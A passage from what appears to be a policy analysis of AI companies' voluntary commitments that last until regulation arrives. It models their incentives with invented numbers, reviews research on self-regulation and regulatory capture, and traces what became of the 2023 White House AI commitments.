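The promise therefore gives a company a direct reason to want a law and to want it soon. It strengthens the company's reason to want a weak law only when a weaker law would pass sooner.

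Amodei, for example, expresses the second wish without the third. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that the situation is urgent but that a federal AI bill should still be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. Such public statements are weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants than what it asks legislators for in private. Safety advocates objected to the company's own leaked draft bill.

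#### A promise with a fixed end date

Amazon's one-year moratorium was to end with or without a law. Under a promise like that, the company in the example gives up at most 100. If neither law can pass within the year, the promise does not strengthen the company's preference for the weak one, because it will be selling again before either passes.

But a fixed date also removes most of the reason to want a law. After its year out, the company would earn 900 over the remaining nine years if Congress did nothing and 820 if the weak law passed after two years, so it would prefer no law. Amazon's promise therefore gave it no financial reason to want Congress to act, though it may well have been sincere in hoping that Congress would.

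### Who decides that the law is strong enough

So far, either law has released the company from its promise. Suppose instead that the promise ends only if an independent outsider certifies that the law is strong. The weak law is then worth 0 to the company, while the strong law is still worth 320 after two years or 200 after five. The company now has an incentive to prefer the strong law. It may even oppose the weak one, because legislators who pass it might consider the matter closed.

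However, the company would then have an incentive to influence the outsider, because persuading it to certify a weak law that passed after two years would be worth up to 720. The outcome would depend largely on how the company wrote the test and whom it chose to apply it.

If the company applies the test itself, it is in the same position as in the original example, but also has the discomfort of explaining why a weak law is good enough. Microsoft would be in this position if Congress passed a mild law.

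Anthropic faced a similar incentive under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, which required costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reached certain capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that because Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached them, it had an incentive not to declare that one had. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, though he is hardly a neutral judge of that. Still, companies seldom discuss this pressure, and he felt it in an organization that takes these risks more seriously than most.

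### If the promise is cheap to keep

An interim code lets the company keep selling. Suppose the code costs 5 a year to follow, so the company earns 95 a year until a law replaces the code. The company would earn less under the weak law (90) or the strong one (40), so even with the code in place it prefers no law to either.

The code also adds little to the company's preference for a weak law. If the weak law would pass after two years and the strong law after five, the gap between the two outcomes is 235 for a company with the code and 220 for a company without one. The extra 15 comes from paying for the code for three more years.

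The code might still be a good investment if it makes a law less likely. Suppose a strong law has a 50 percent chance of passing after two years, and no other law is under consideration. The law would cost the company 480 if it passed, so the expected cost is 240. If adopting the code lowers the chance to 40 percent, the expected cost falls to 226, including what the company spends on the code.

AI companies have sometimes proposed this kind of exchange openly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes them asking the US government for regulatory relief in return for voluntary cooperation and citing competition with other countries as the reason.

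But a code can also make a law more likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, expected them to have this effect. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he argued that they inform regulators about existing practices and build momentum for the idea that serious precautions can be necessary. He added that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder. One commenter replied that these policies "support regulatory capture" because companies would lobby governments to adopt their own inadequate framework, creating a perception of safety.

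With the invented numbers, a company that agreed with Christiano and cared only about money would not adopt the code, because it would be paying 5 a year to bring about a law it did not want. If such a company adopts it anyway, it probably expects the code to hold off a law, or at least expects to gain more from a better reputation than the code costs.

The numbers also partly support the commenter's worry. A law that required everyone to follow the code would leave the company at 95 a year, so the company would lose nothing by supporting it, and would gain if its rivals had been doing less than the code requires. Karnofsky observed that regulators find it much easier to require practices that AI developers already carry out. The easiest law to pass may therefore be the one that costs the companies least, although it could still raise standards among firms that had no code.

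### If rivals have made no promise

While a company stays out of a market, its rivals can take its customers. Suppose it permanently loses 5 percent of them each year it is away. Waiting a third year for the weak law would then cost it about 113 instead of 90, so it would be in more of a hurry.

A law is worth more to the company if it also binds its rivals. If a strong law forced out vendors with inaccurate software, and their customers moved to the company, its yearly income under that law might rise from 40 to 70. If either law would take effect after two years, the weak law would still be worth more, but by 160 (720 against 560) instead of 400. If the company's yearly income under the strong law rose above 90, it would prefer that law whether or not it had promised anything. Seeking a law because it hurts rivals is a form of what antitrust lawyers call "raising rivals' costs". In *The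 Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a similar but more favorable result, in which stronger and well-placed safety rules can leave every regulated company better off.

Competition may help explain why Microsoft was asking for rules in 2018, before it had promised anything (Fortune, 2018). A law could have bound the vendors that were free to accept the deals Microsoft turned down. Without that benefit, a company that lost income under any law, as in the original example, would have had reason to keep quiet. On the day of the promise, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft won't sell police facial recognition until there's a national law*, Smith worried that responsible companies would lose the market to those that took no stand.

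Amodei (2026) used the same reasoning about slowing down AI, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Critics see a commercial motive. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got the regulation he wanted. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race.

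Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei answered the charge by saying the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, because a company that wanted only protection from them would not exempt them. It is a weaker answer to Karpf, since a rule that slowed all the leading companies equally would leave the leader in front.

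### The promise has to be worth keeping

All of these incentives depend on the company keeping its word. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than the sales it gives up while waiting, which come to 200 for a two-year wait and 500 for a five-year one. That cost might come from angry customers, employees who quit, and legislators who no longer trust the company.

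Suppose breaking the promise costs the company 300. It will wait two years for the weak law. If the strong law is coming in five years, it will break the promise at once and sell throughout, because that leaves it with 400 instead of 200. The company then ends up with 320 more under the weak law than under the strong one. The promise has widened that gap by 100, whereas it would have widened it by 300 if the company had kept the promise in both cases. If breaking the promise cost 150, the company would break it in either case, and the promise would not strengthen its preference for the weak law.

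A promise that would win a company's support for any law if it were unbreakable may win its support only for a weak law if the promise is fairly cheap to break. With no law in sight, the company with a breaking cost of 300 would break its promise and end up with 700. It would support the weak law after two years, which is worth slightly more (720), but oppose the strong law after two years, which is worth only 320. Breaking the promise would have to cost more than 680 before the company preferred that strong law to no law.

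The Los Angeles Times reported that Microsoft had no US police customers, so Microsoft probably had little money at stake. It therefore had little temptation to break its promise, and the promise gave it little extra reason to lobby for a weak law.

A frontier AI company that paused would give up far more. Karnofsky believed no frontier company would actually pause or slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy like Anthropic's. He expected that a company that had made such a commitment just to look good would abandon it once it clearly began to hurt. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. If they are right, the promise gives the company hardly any new reason to weaken a law, but it also does little to restrain the company. *Voluntary safety commitments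 provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) simulated an AI race and found that voluntary commitments led to good outcomes when peers or an institution punished those who broke them.

### What the numbers leave out

The example assumes that everyone knows which law will pass and when. But a bill may fail, and for a company that has promised to wait, a risk of failure works much like a delay. Suppose both laws would take two years, but the weak one has a 90 percent chance of passing and the strong one only 50 percent, with no second attempt at either. The expected gap in favor of the weak law is 488 with the promise and 168 without it, so the promise adds 320 even though the two laws would arrive at the same time.

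Lobbying is also free in the example. Suppose instead that it costs 50 and raises the chance of getting the weak law rather than the strong one by ten percentage points, so it changes the outcome one time in ten. If the weak law takes two years to pass and the strong one takes five, that extra chance is worth 22 to a company with no promise and 52 to a company that has made one. Both companies have a motive to weaken the law, but only the second would pay for the lobbying.

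The largest omission is that people who run companies may want a strong law because they think it is right. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who supports much of what Amodei proposes, accepts this only in part, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model in the same essay that called for legislation. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down would do that, but so might one that was giving up a little now in the hope of a law that would bind its rivals.

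Such a promise can lead even directors who sincerely want a strong law to support a weak one. Suppose they would sacrifice 300 to see the strong law pass instead of the weak one, and that the weak law would take two years and the strong one five. If the company had promised nothing, they would support the strong law, because doing so would cost 220. Once the company has promised to stay out until a law passes, that cost rises to 520, and they would support the weak law.

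## What does research on self-regulation and regulatory capture show?

Companies can use voluntary restraint to hold off a law, and economists have modeled when they are likely to do so and when this harms the public. There is less evidence than theory. In experiments, modest voluntary programs reduced people's support for regulation, and a large study of chemical plants found no evidence that the industry's code reduced its members' pollution. It is harder to show that an industry captured a law, because researchers have to establish what the law would have been without the industry's influence. None of these studies tests a commitment that ends when a law passes.

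### Restraint that makes a law not worth fighting for

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled an industry that pollutes and consumers who dislike the pollution. The firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They cannot reverse this cut, perhaps because they have built a cleaner process into their plants. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and their relative spending determines how much more the law makes the firms cut. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

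To find out what the firms will do, the economists work backward from the consumers' decision. Call the voluntary cut *V* and the further cut that a law would require *M*. Let *U* be the value to a consumer of a given total cut, after allowing for higher prices. A campaign costs each consumer *f* to organize and *m* in lobbying. Consumers stay out of politics if

*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *M*) − *m* − *f*.

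The firms look for the smallest voluntary cut that satisfies this condition. They make it if it costs them less than the law and the lobbying would.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave everyone better off. Suppose that if the firms did nothing, consumers would win a law worth 100 to them through a campaign costing them 30, leaving 70. Now suppose the firms voluntarily make a pollution cut worth 75 to consumers. A campaign could still raise the total to 102, but it would cost 28 and leave only 74, so consumers don't campaign. The firms make a smaller cut than the law would have required. The air is dirtier than it would have been under the law, but consumers are 5 better off because they avoid the cost of the campaign.

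This depends on the voluntary cut raising the total a campaign would end with (from 100 to 102 in the example). Maxwell and colleagues show that it does when one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Consumers who decide not to campaign from that stronger position must gain from the deal. If the voluntary cut instead weakened their threat to campaign, they could lose. In the 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues also accept that the law produced by lobbying is already weaker than would be best for society, and that self-regulation may leave pollution even further from the best level.

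If the cost of organizing is very high, consumers will never campaign and the firms do nothing. If it is very low, buying off the campaign may cost the firms more than fighting it. Firms make voluntary cuts when the cost is in between, and they cut less as organizing gets harder. The 1998 version concludes that a government could leave consumers worse off by paying for them to take part in politics, because firms might give up on voluntary measures.

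The model does not include an end condition, but adding one would change the calculation. As modeled, a law adds to what the firms have already done. If the voluntary cut lapsed when a law passed, a campaign would leave consumers with 70 again instead of 74, so the firms could prevent the campaign with a smaller cut, worth just over 70. Consumers would then gain almost nothing.

#### The evidence from toxic emissions

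Maxwell and colleagues tested a prediction that firms cut pollution more when the threat of regulation is greater. They used US state data on releases of seventeen toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40 percent in those years although, according to the paper, the chemicals were unregulated.

Nobody can observe a threat of regulation directly, so the economists used a proxy, the share of a state's population that belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Pollution may itself affect membership, since people may join such groups because their state is polluted, and people inclined to join may avoid living in polluted states. The economists therefore first estimated membership from other features of each state, such as education and how people voted, and then used that estimate to explain toxic releases per dollar of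 goods shipped. States with higher estimated membership had significantly lower releases.

The result fits the theory, but it does not show that firms were trying to prevent a law. States with more graduates and fewer Republican voters may have had cleaner factories for other reasons. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act in November 1990 and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate 189 toxic air pollutants, so by the end of the period some firms may have been preparing for rules they knew were coming.

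Publicity is another possible cause. In June 1989 the EPA first published how much each plant had released, and one study that Maxwell and colleagues cite found that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Another found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their peers. Maxwell and colleagues take this as a sign that easier access to information made regulation more likely. But companies could also have cut emissions because they were worried about their investors and neighbors.

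### Agreements made under threat

Amazon and Microsoft announced their 2020 promises on their own, but the White House helped set the terms of the 2023 AI commitments. Economists usually model commitments negotiated with government as a bargain. Segerson and Miceli (1998) developed an influential version in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, in which a regulator and a polluter negotiate, both knowing that the legislature might act if they fail to agree.

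Suppose a strict law would cost a firm 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing. Without an agreement with the regulator, the firm's expected cost is 40, so it will sign any agreement that costs it less than that. If the chance of the law passing rises to 80 percent, the firm's limit rises to 80. The regulator also has a minimum it will accept, since it can reject a weak offer and wait to see whether the legislature passes the law. Any agreement between the regulator's minimum and the firm's maximum benefits both, and bargaining power determines where they settle. In the 40 percent case, a regulator that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets an agreement that costs the firm close to 40. If the firm can make such an offer instead, it gives little more than the regulator's minimum.

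In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both. The more likely a law is, the larger the cut in pollution generally is under the agreement, and if the law is likely enough, the cut may even reach the best level for society. When there are several firms, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law, and there may be no agreement at all.

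An agreement that is better for the public than a 40 percent chance of a strict law may still be much worse than the strict law. When the seven AI developers made their commitments in July 2023, Congress had no bill close to passing. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, the government should therefore have been able to get only modest promises.

#### When companies act before the bargaining starts

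A company may also take voluntary steps before it negotiates with the regulator. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, found that these steps can hurt the public, even though they reduce pollution at the time.

In their model, the regulator has to gather evidence and persuade legislators to get a law passed, and more effort makes a law more likely. The regulator makes more effort when the law would be a bigger improvement on what the firm already does. If the firm has already cleaned up somewhat, the law would achieve less, so the regulator makes less effort and the chance of a law falls.

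If the regulator's only option is legislation, the public still benefits from the firm's voluntary steps, because the regulator can push as hard as before and the public keeps the voluntary cut if the bill fails. But if the regulator can negotiate, voluntary steps that make a law less likely also lead to a milder agreement. The firm then takes those steps only when they reduce what the agreement requires, so the public ends up with less than it would have without them. Fleckinger and Glachant found that a firm takes voluntary steps in this case only when the regulator is a tough negotiator, because it expects a good deal from a weak one anyway.

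These results still hold when the firm can lobby too, but not when the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is instead of whether it passes. In that case, self-regulation makes no difference to the public. This seriously limits how well the results apply to AI, where people argue about both whether a law should pass and how strict it should be.

The 2020 facial-recognition promises are closer to the case in which legislation is the only option, because no federal agency was negotiating with the vendors. The 2023 commitments are closer to the other case, in that the developers had already adopted some of the practices before the White House asked for them. Nobody has measured whether this early adoption led the White House to ask for less.

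*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* reaches a more favorable conclusion about agreements. In its model, environmental and industry lobbies compete over whether a pollution limit passes, and an agreement that improves on the limit always emerges. This model concerns whether to have an agreement, while Fleckinger and Glachant warn about what a firm does beforehand to weaken it, so the two conflict less than they appear to.

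### Tests on people and on chemical plants

Voluntary action can forestall a law only if it changes the minds of people who would otherwise demand one. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this with experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

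This worked even on activists and officials, who might be expected to see through it. The finding about whole industries also matters for AI, because a handful of leading developers can sign a code together and look like the whole industry. However, the experiments measured what people wanted, and a legislature can pass a law despite reduced support or fail to pass a popular one. A code might also have a different effect if its signers describe it as temporary, since they would be saying that a law should follow. An experiment could easily test this by describing the same program to some people as permanent and to others as lasting until a law passes.

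Holding off a law does less harm if the voluntary program works. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examined one of the best-known programs, Responsible Care, which the main US chemical trade association adopted in October 1989. The industry badly needed public support. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier.

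Every member of the association had to adopt the program, which listed more than a hundred management practices but set no targets for emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, and one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it.

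King and Lenox used EPA data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Members owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each release by its toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

The companies that took part in 1990 tended to be dirtier than their peers. After that, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than they had before the program.

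Neither of King and Lenox's analyses found any benefit from membership, but it would be too strong to say that joining made companies worse. Their second analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies, and the gap between members and others was no longer statistically significant. However, it relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, when membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start.

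King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where an industry institute appears to have made plants much safer. A federal regulator backed the institute, which twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that a voluntary program probably needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. This is a problem for an interim code, which applies while no regulator has the power to punish. Responsible Care is a reason for the next section, on the record of the AI codes, to look at companies' conduct as well as their signatures.

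### What would count as proof of capture

An industry that cannot prevent a law may still try to capture it. George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* made regulatory capture a central idea in economics. It concluded that regulation is, in general, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

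Stigler treated regulation as something that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. It can give an industry things it cannot get in a market, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors. The cost is spread over many people, each of whom loses too little to bother organizing. One of his tests used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted low limits to hold back a new competitor. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks were less of a threat.

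Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, *Regulatory Capture*, covers the work that followed, much of which concerns information. Suppose a regulator learns that a company's costs are lower than the legislature thinks. The company would like the regulator to keep quiet, because the truth would lead to lower prices, and it may offer a reward such as a future job. But an official who hopes to be hired may also want to show skill by being tough. Dal Bó also discusses a comparison of US states, in which electricity tended to be cheaper where voters elected the utility regulators than where politicians appointed them. This suggests that it matters who the regulator answers to, though it does not show that a particular company captured a particular regulator.

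Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars had been far too quick to diagnose capture. By their definition, a policy counts as captured only if the industry brought that about by its own intent and action. In his chapter on detection, Carpenter writes that an investigator must first say what the public interest would require, and be open to argument about it. The investigator must then show that policy moved away from that point toward what the industry wanted, that the industry intended the move, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

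*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. A company may favor a rule because it is a good one, or support it because the company could not stop it. Washington State's 2020 facial-recognition law shows how hard capture is to establish, because no public evidence ties the weaknesses of the final text to Microsoft's lobbying.

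Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence has made the regulation worse but the public is still better off with it. Stigler mostly had in mind industries that want rules to keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss's book also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens rules or keeps them from being written.

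Dickinson fears the kind of capture Stigler described. He argues that large technology companies are likely to shape any new statute on AI, so legislatures should rely instead on general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. His argument has some force against complicated rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But his advice offers little protection against corrosive capture, because a company that wants no new rules would welcome it.

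### Two companies that supported regulation

Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco. In the 1990s it had sued to stop the agency from taking that power. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, still opposed the law. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's leading brand.

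They had a point about competition. The law restricted advertising, which well-known brands need less than their challengers do. It also required FDA clearance for cigarettes that differed from those already on the market. It banned fruit and candy flavors but not menthol, and it barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring them to contain no nicotine.

The evidence of motive is unusually good because lawsuits had forced Philip Morris to release internal documents. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied them for a 2005 article in the journal *Tobacco Control*. They found that the company wanted regulation to gain legitimacy, present itself as responsible, and improve its position in court. It also lobbied openly for the bill.

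It is much less clear that the law moved away from the public interest, so this looks like weak capture at most. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, so the alternative might have been no federal regulation. Major health groups, including the American Cancer Society and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, also supported the bill. The law gave the FDA substantial powers, which the agency used in January 2025 to propose cutting nicotine in cigarettes to levels too low to sustain addiction. The public probably gained if Philip Morris's support helped pass a law that would otherwise have failed, but it lost something if a stricter bill could have passed without the company. There is no way to test which would have happened.

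The oil company ExxonMobil had publicly backed a carbon tax since 2009. In June 2021 Unearthed, the journalism unit of Greenpeace UK, published a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, who thought he was talking to a recruiter. He said that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a "talking point". ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and said they did not represent the company's position. That August the Climate Leadership Council, which promotes a carbon tax, suspended ExxonMobil, one of its founding members.

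The lobbyist's boast to a supposed recruiter is direct evidence that at least one of the people in charge of ExxonMobil's lobbying saw the carbon tax as safe to support because it would not pass. It doesn't show what the whole company intended. No carbon tax passed, but there is no good evidence that ExxonMobil's endorsement was the reason, since many politicians opposed the tax anyway.

Philip Morris's support for the bill raised questions about what the bill contained and which competitors it would hurt, while ExxonMobil's support for the tax raised the question of whether the company was doing anything to get it enacted. A sales moratorium gives some protection against support without action, because the company loses sales until the law passes. ExxonMobil kept selling oil, and a company with a cheap interim code is in much the same position.

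### Evidence about AI

Research on capture in AI policy is young, and most of it deals with how companies might influence officials. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. The first two outcomes are closer to corrosive capture than to the kind Stigler described. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten described influence over academic research, and nine described how companies manage what information gets out.

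Interviews like these are useful for deciding what to investigate. They record what informed people believe, and in 2024 there were few binding AI laws to check those beliefs against.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The twenty-one witnesses, who testified over about fifteen hours, overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that witnesses used stories about AI's past and future to make some kinds of regulation seem natural and others unworkable or even un-American. Witnesses could plausibly set an agenda this way. But legislators also need to hear from the people who build the systems, and the makeup of a witness list cannot show that any senator's mind changed.

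Tran and colleagues studied written comments to federal agencies, which anyone can submit, to investigate "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying more material, and more technical material, than anyone else can match. They collected 40 AI-related federal proposals and requests for information that had led to a government response. After removing very short submissions, mass mailings and unreadable files, they had 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

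Relative to their length, business comments to agencies contained less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society groups, which cited significantly more research and law. If companies were flooding agencies with evidence, we would expect the opposite. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a route to information capture.

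This is the best quantitative evidence so far on one channel of influence, and it contradicts the usual account. But it doesn't capture cases where a company persuades an agency with a technical recommendation that cites nothing, or in a meeting without submitting a comment. Tran and colleagues also measured what people sent to the agencies, not what the agencies did with it. Earlier research that they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have had disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change.

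Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety techniques can themselves serve as arguments against regulation, which is a subtler form of influence. When a company develops its own tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, officials may come to treat those tests as the natural standard and leave oversight to voluntary schemes that the industry controls. This argument applies directly to interim codes, because a law could adopt them. But a test that is convenient for a company can still be a good one, and governments have often made sensible laws out of existing industry practice. Showing capture would mean comparing the company's test with a better one that officials could have required.

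A weak law can also do harm without lobbying. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. Both invest in safety, and they share the revenue, which is higher when the finished product is safer. A government can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist, or both.

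Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any law the developer would bring the system to a safety level of 4 and the specialist would add another 4, for a total of 8. The government then requires specialists to bring the product to 7, which it already exceeds, and asks nothing of the developer. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 7 even if the developer does nothing, so it can spend nothing on safety and still collect its share of the revenue from a product at level 7. If the revenue split stays the same, this pays better than investing, so safety falls from 8 to 7 and the specialist does nearly all the work.

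Laufer and colleagues found that this backfiring occurs under a wide range of assumptions. In one of their examples, with one developer and three specialists, regulating only the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields. Setting suitable minimum safety levels for both the developer and the specialists prevented this. The model omits important factors, such as lawsuits and the developer's reputation, and nobody has tested it against a real AI law.

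A general-purpose AI developer that had promised certain safeguards until regulation arrived could gain from a law that applied only to its customers, because that law could release it from the promise. The 2023 White House clause does not specify whom the regulations must bind.

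## What happened to voluntary AI codes meant to last until a law arrived?

The companies that signed the White House AI commitments in 2023 intended to keep them until regulations replaced them. Nobody formally ended the commitments when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, but by then only three of the sixteen signatories had told a reporter plainly that they would keep them. Canada's generative AI code was meant to apply until a particular bill became law, but the bill died. In September 2026, six US companies signed a new accord that mentions a law only as something that might make sense later.

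### What the White House commitments asked for

Besides the promises on red-teaming, model weights and labeling, the companies that signed the White House list agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who report flaws, publish a report on each significant new model, and prioritize research on harms such as bias. Their eighth commitment was to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer, which they already had good commercial reasons to do.

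Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The White House presented the commitments as temporary from the start, and its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action".

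The commitments last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", but the clause doesn't specify how many of the eight issues the regulations have to cover. It also doesn't provide for the commitments to resume if a later government repeals those regulations.

### Could an existing law have ended them?

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected model weights. A signatory could have argued that the order covered much of what it had promised on testing, security and information sharing. If it had dropped those promises on that basis, it would have been bound by neither the promises nor the order after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

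The White House added Apple to the commitments nine months after Biden signed the order, so it evidently did not think the order had replaced them.

The European Union's AI Act is a stronger candidate. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act also has rules on marking AI-generated content. These rules cover the commitments on testing, security and labeling fairly well, and partly cover those on information sharing and public reporting. But the Act doesn't require companies to pay outsiders who find flaws, or to work on cancer and climate change.

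Whether that amounts to "substantially the same issues" depends on how one counts them. A company's lawyers could reasonably say that the Act covers the issues that matter and that the rest were filler. The better argument against them is that the document containing the clause also promises executive action and bipartisan legislation in the United States, so someone who read all of it in 2023 would have expected the replacement to be American.

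State laws are American, but they are narrower. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't cover bias or labeling, though California has a separate labeling law. The clause uses the plural "regulations", so a company could try to count several laws together to cover enough of the list.

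So a signatory that wanted to be free of the 2023 commitments could have declared that EU or California law met the condition for ending them, without needing to weaken any law. But it would have gained very little. The commitments carry no penalties and are easy to keep, and publicly giving up on red-teaming would have been embarrassing. A company can also gradually stop keeping a promise like this without announcing anything.

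### Where the commitments stood after Biden

After Trump won the election in November 2024, a reporter asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep to the commitments, and FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports the answers. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed the importance of America's lead in AI. Amazon and Salesforce expressed support for responsible AI but did not answer the question. FedScoop also published an answer from IBM, but none from the other seven companies.

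In its reply, IBM said it would keep advocating for rules that protect people without burdening business, and it gave "mandatory third-party audits" as an example of a burden. IBM was therefore trying to influence the law by arguing against one kind of strict law, while nominally under a code that was meant to last until a law arrived. However, a company that had signed nothing could have said the same thing, and IBM says it has always held these views on regulation.

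The three companies that gave a clear yes did so after the EU's AI Act had formally entered into force, so they did not think the Act had released them by then. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply, which weakens this evidence. OpenAI had republished the commitments, including the end clause, on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed "White House voluntary commitments" among the measures frontier developers had already adopted. This appears to mean the 2023 list and suggests that OpenAI still found the commitments worth citing, though it does not show that OpenAI still considered itself bound by them.

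The commitments formally survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order, and Wang and colleagues write that they "were not undone". But they had depended on a White House that cared whether companies kept them. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicted that the new administration would put less pressure on AI companies to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals was less worried, because he thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. Both could be right. Losing the pressure would do little harm if the companies would have done the work anyway, though that would also mean the commitments had made little difference.

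### What the signatories could show they had done

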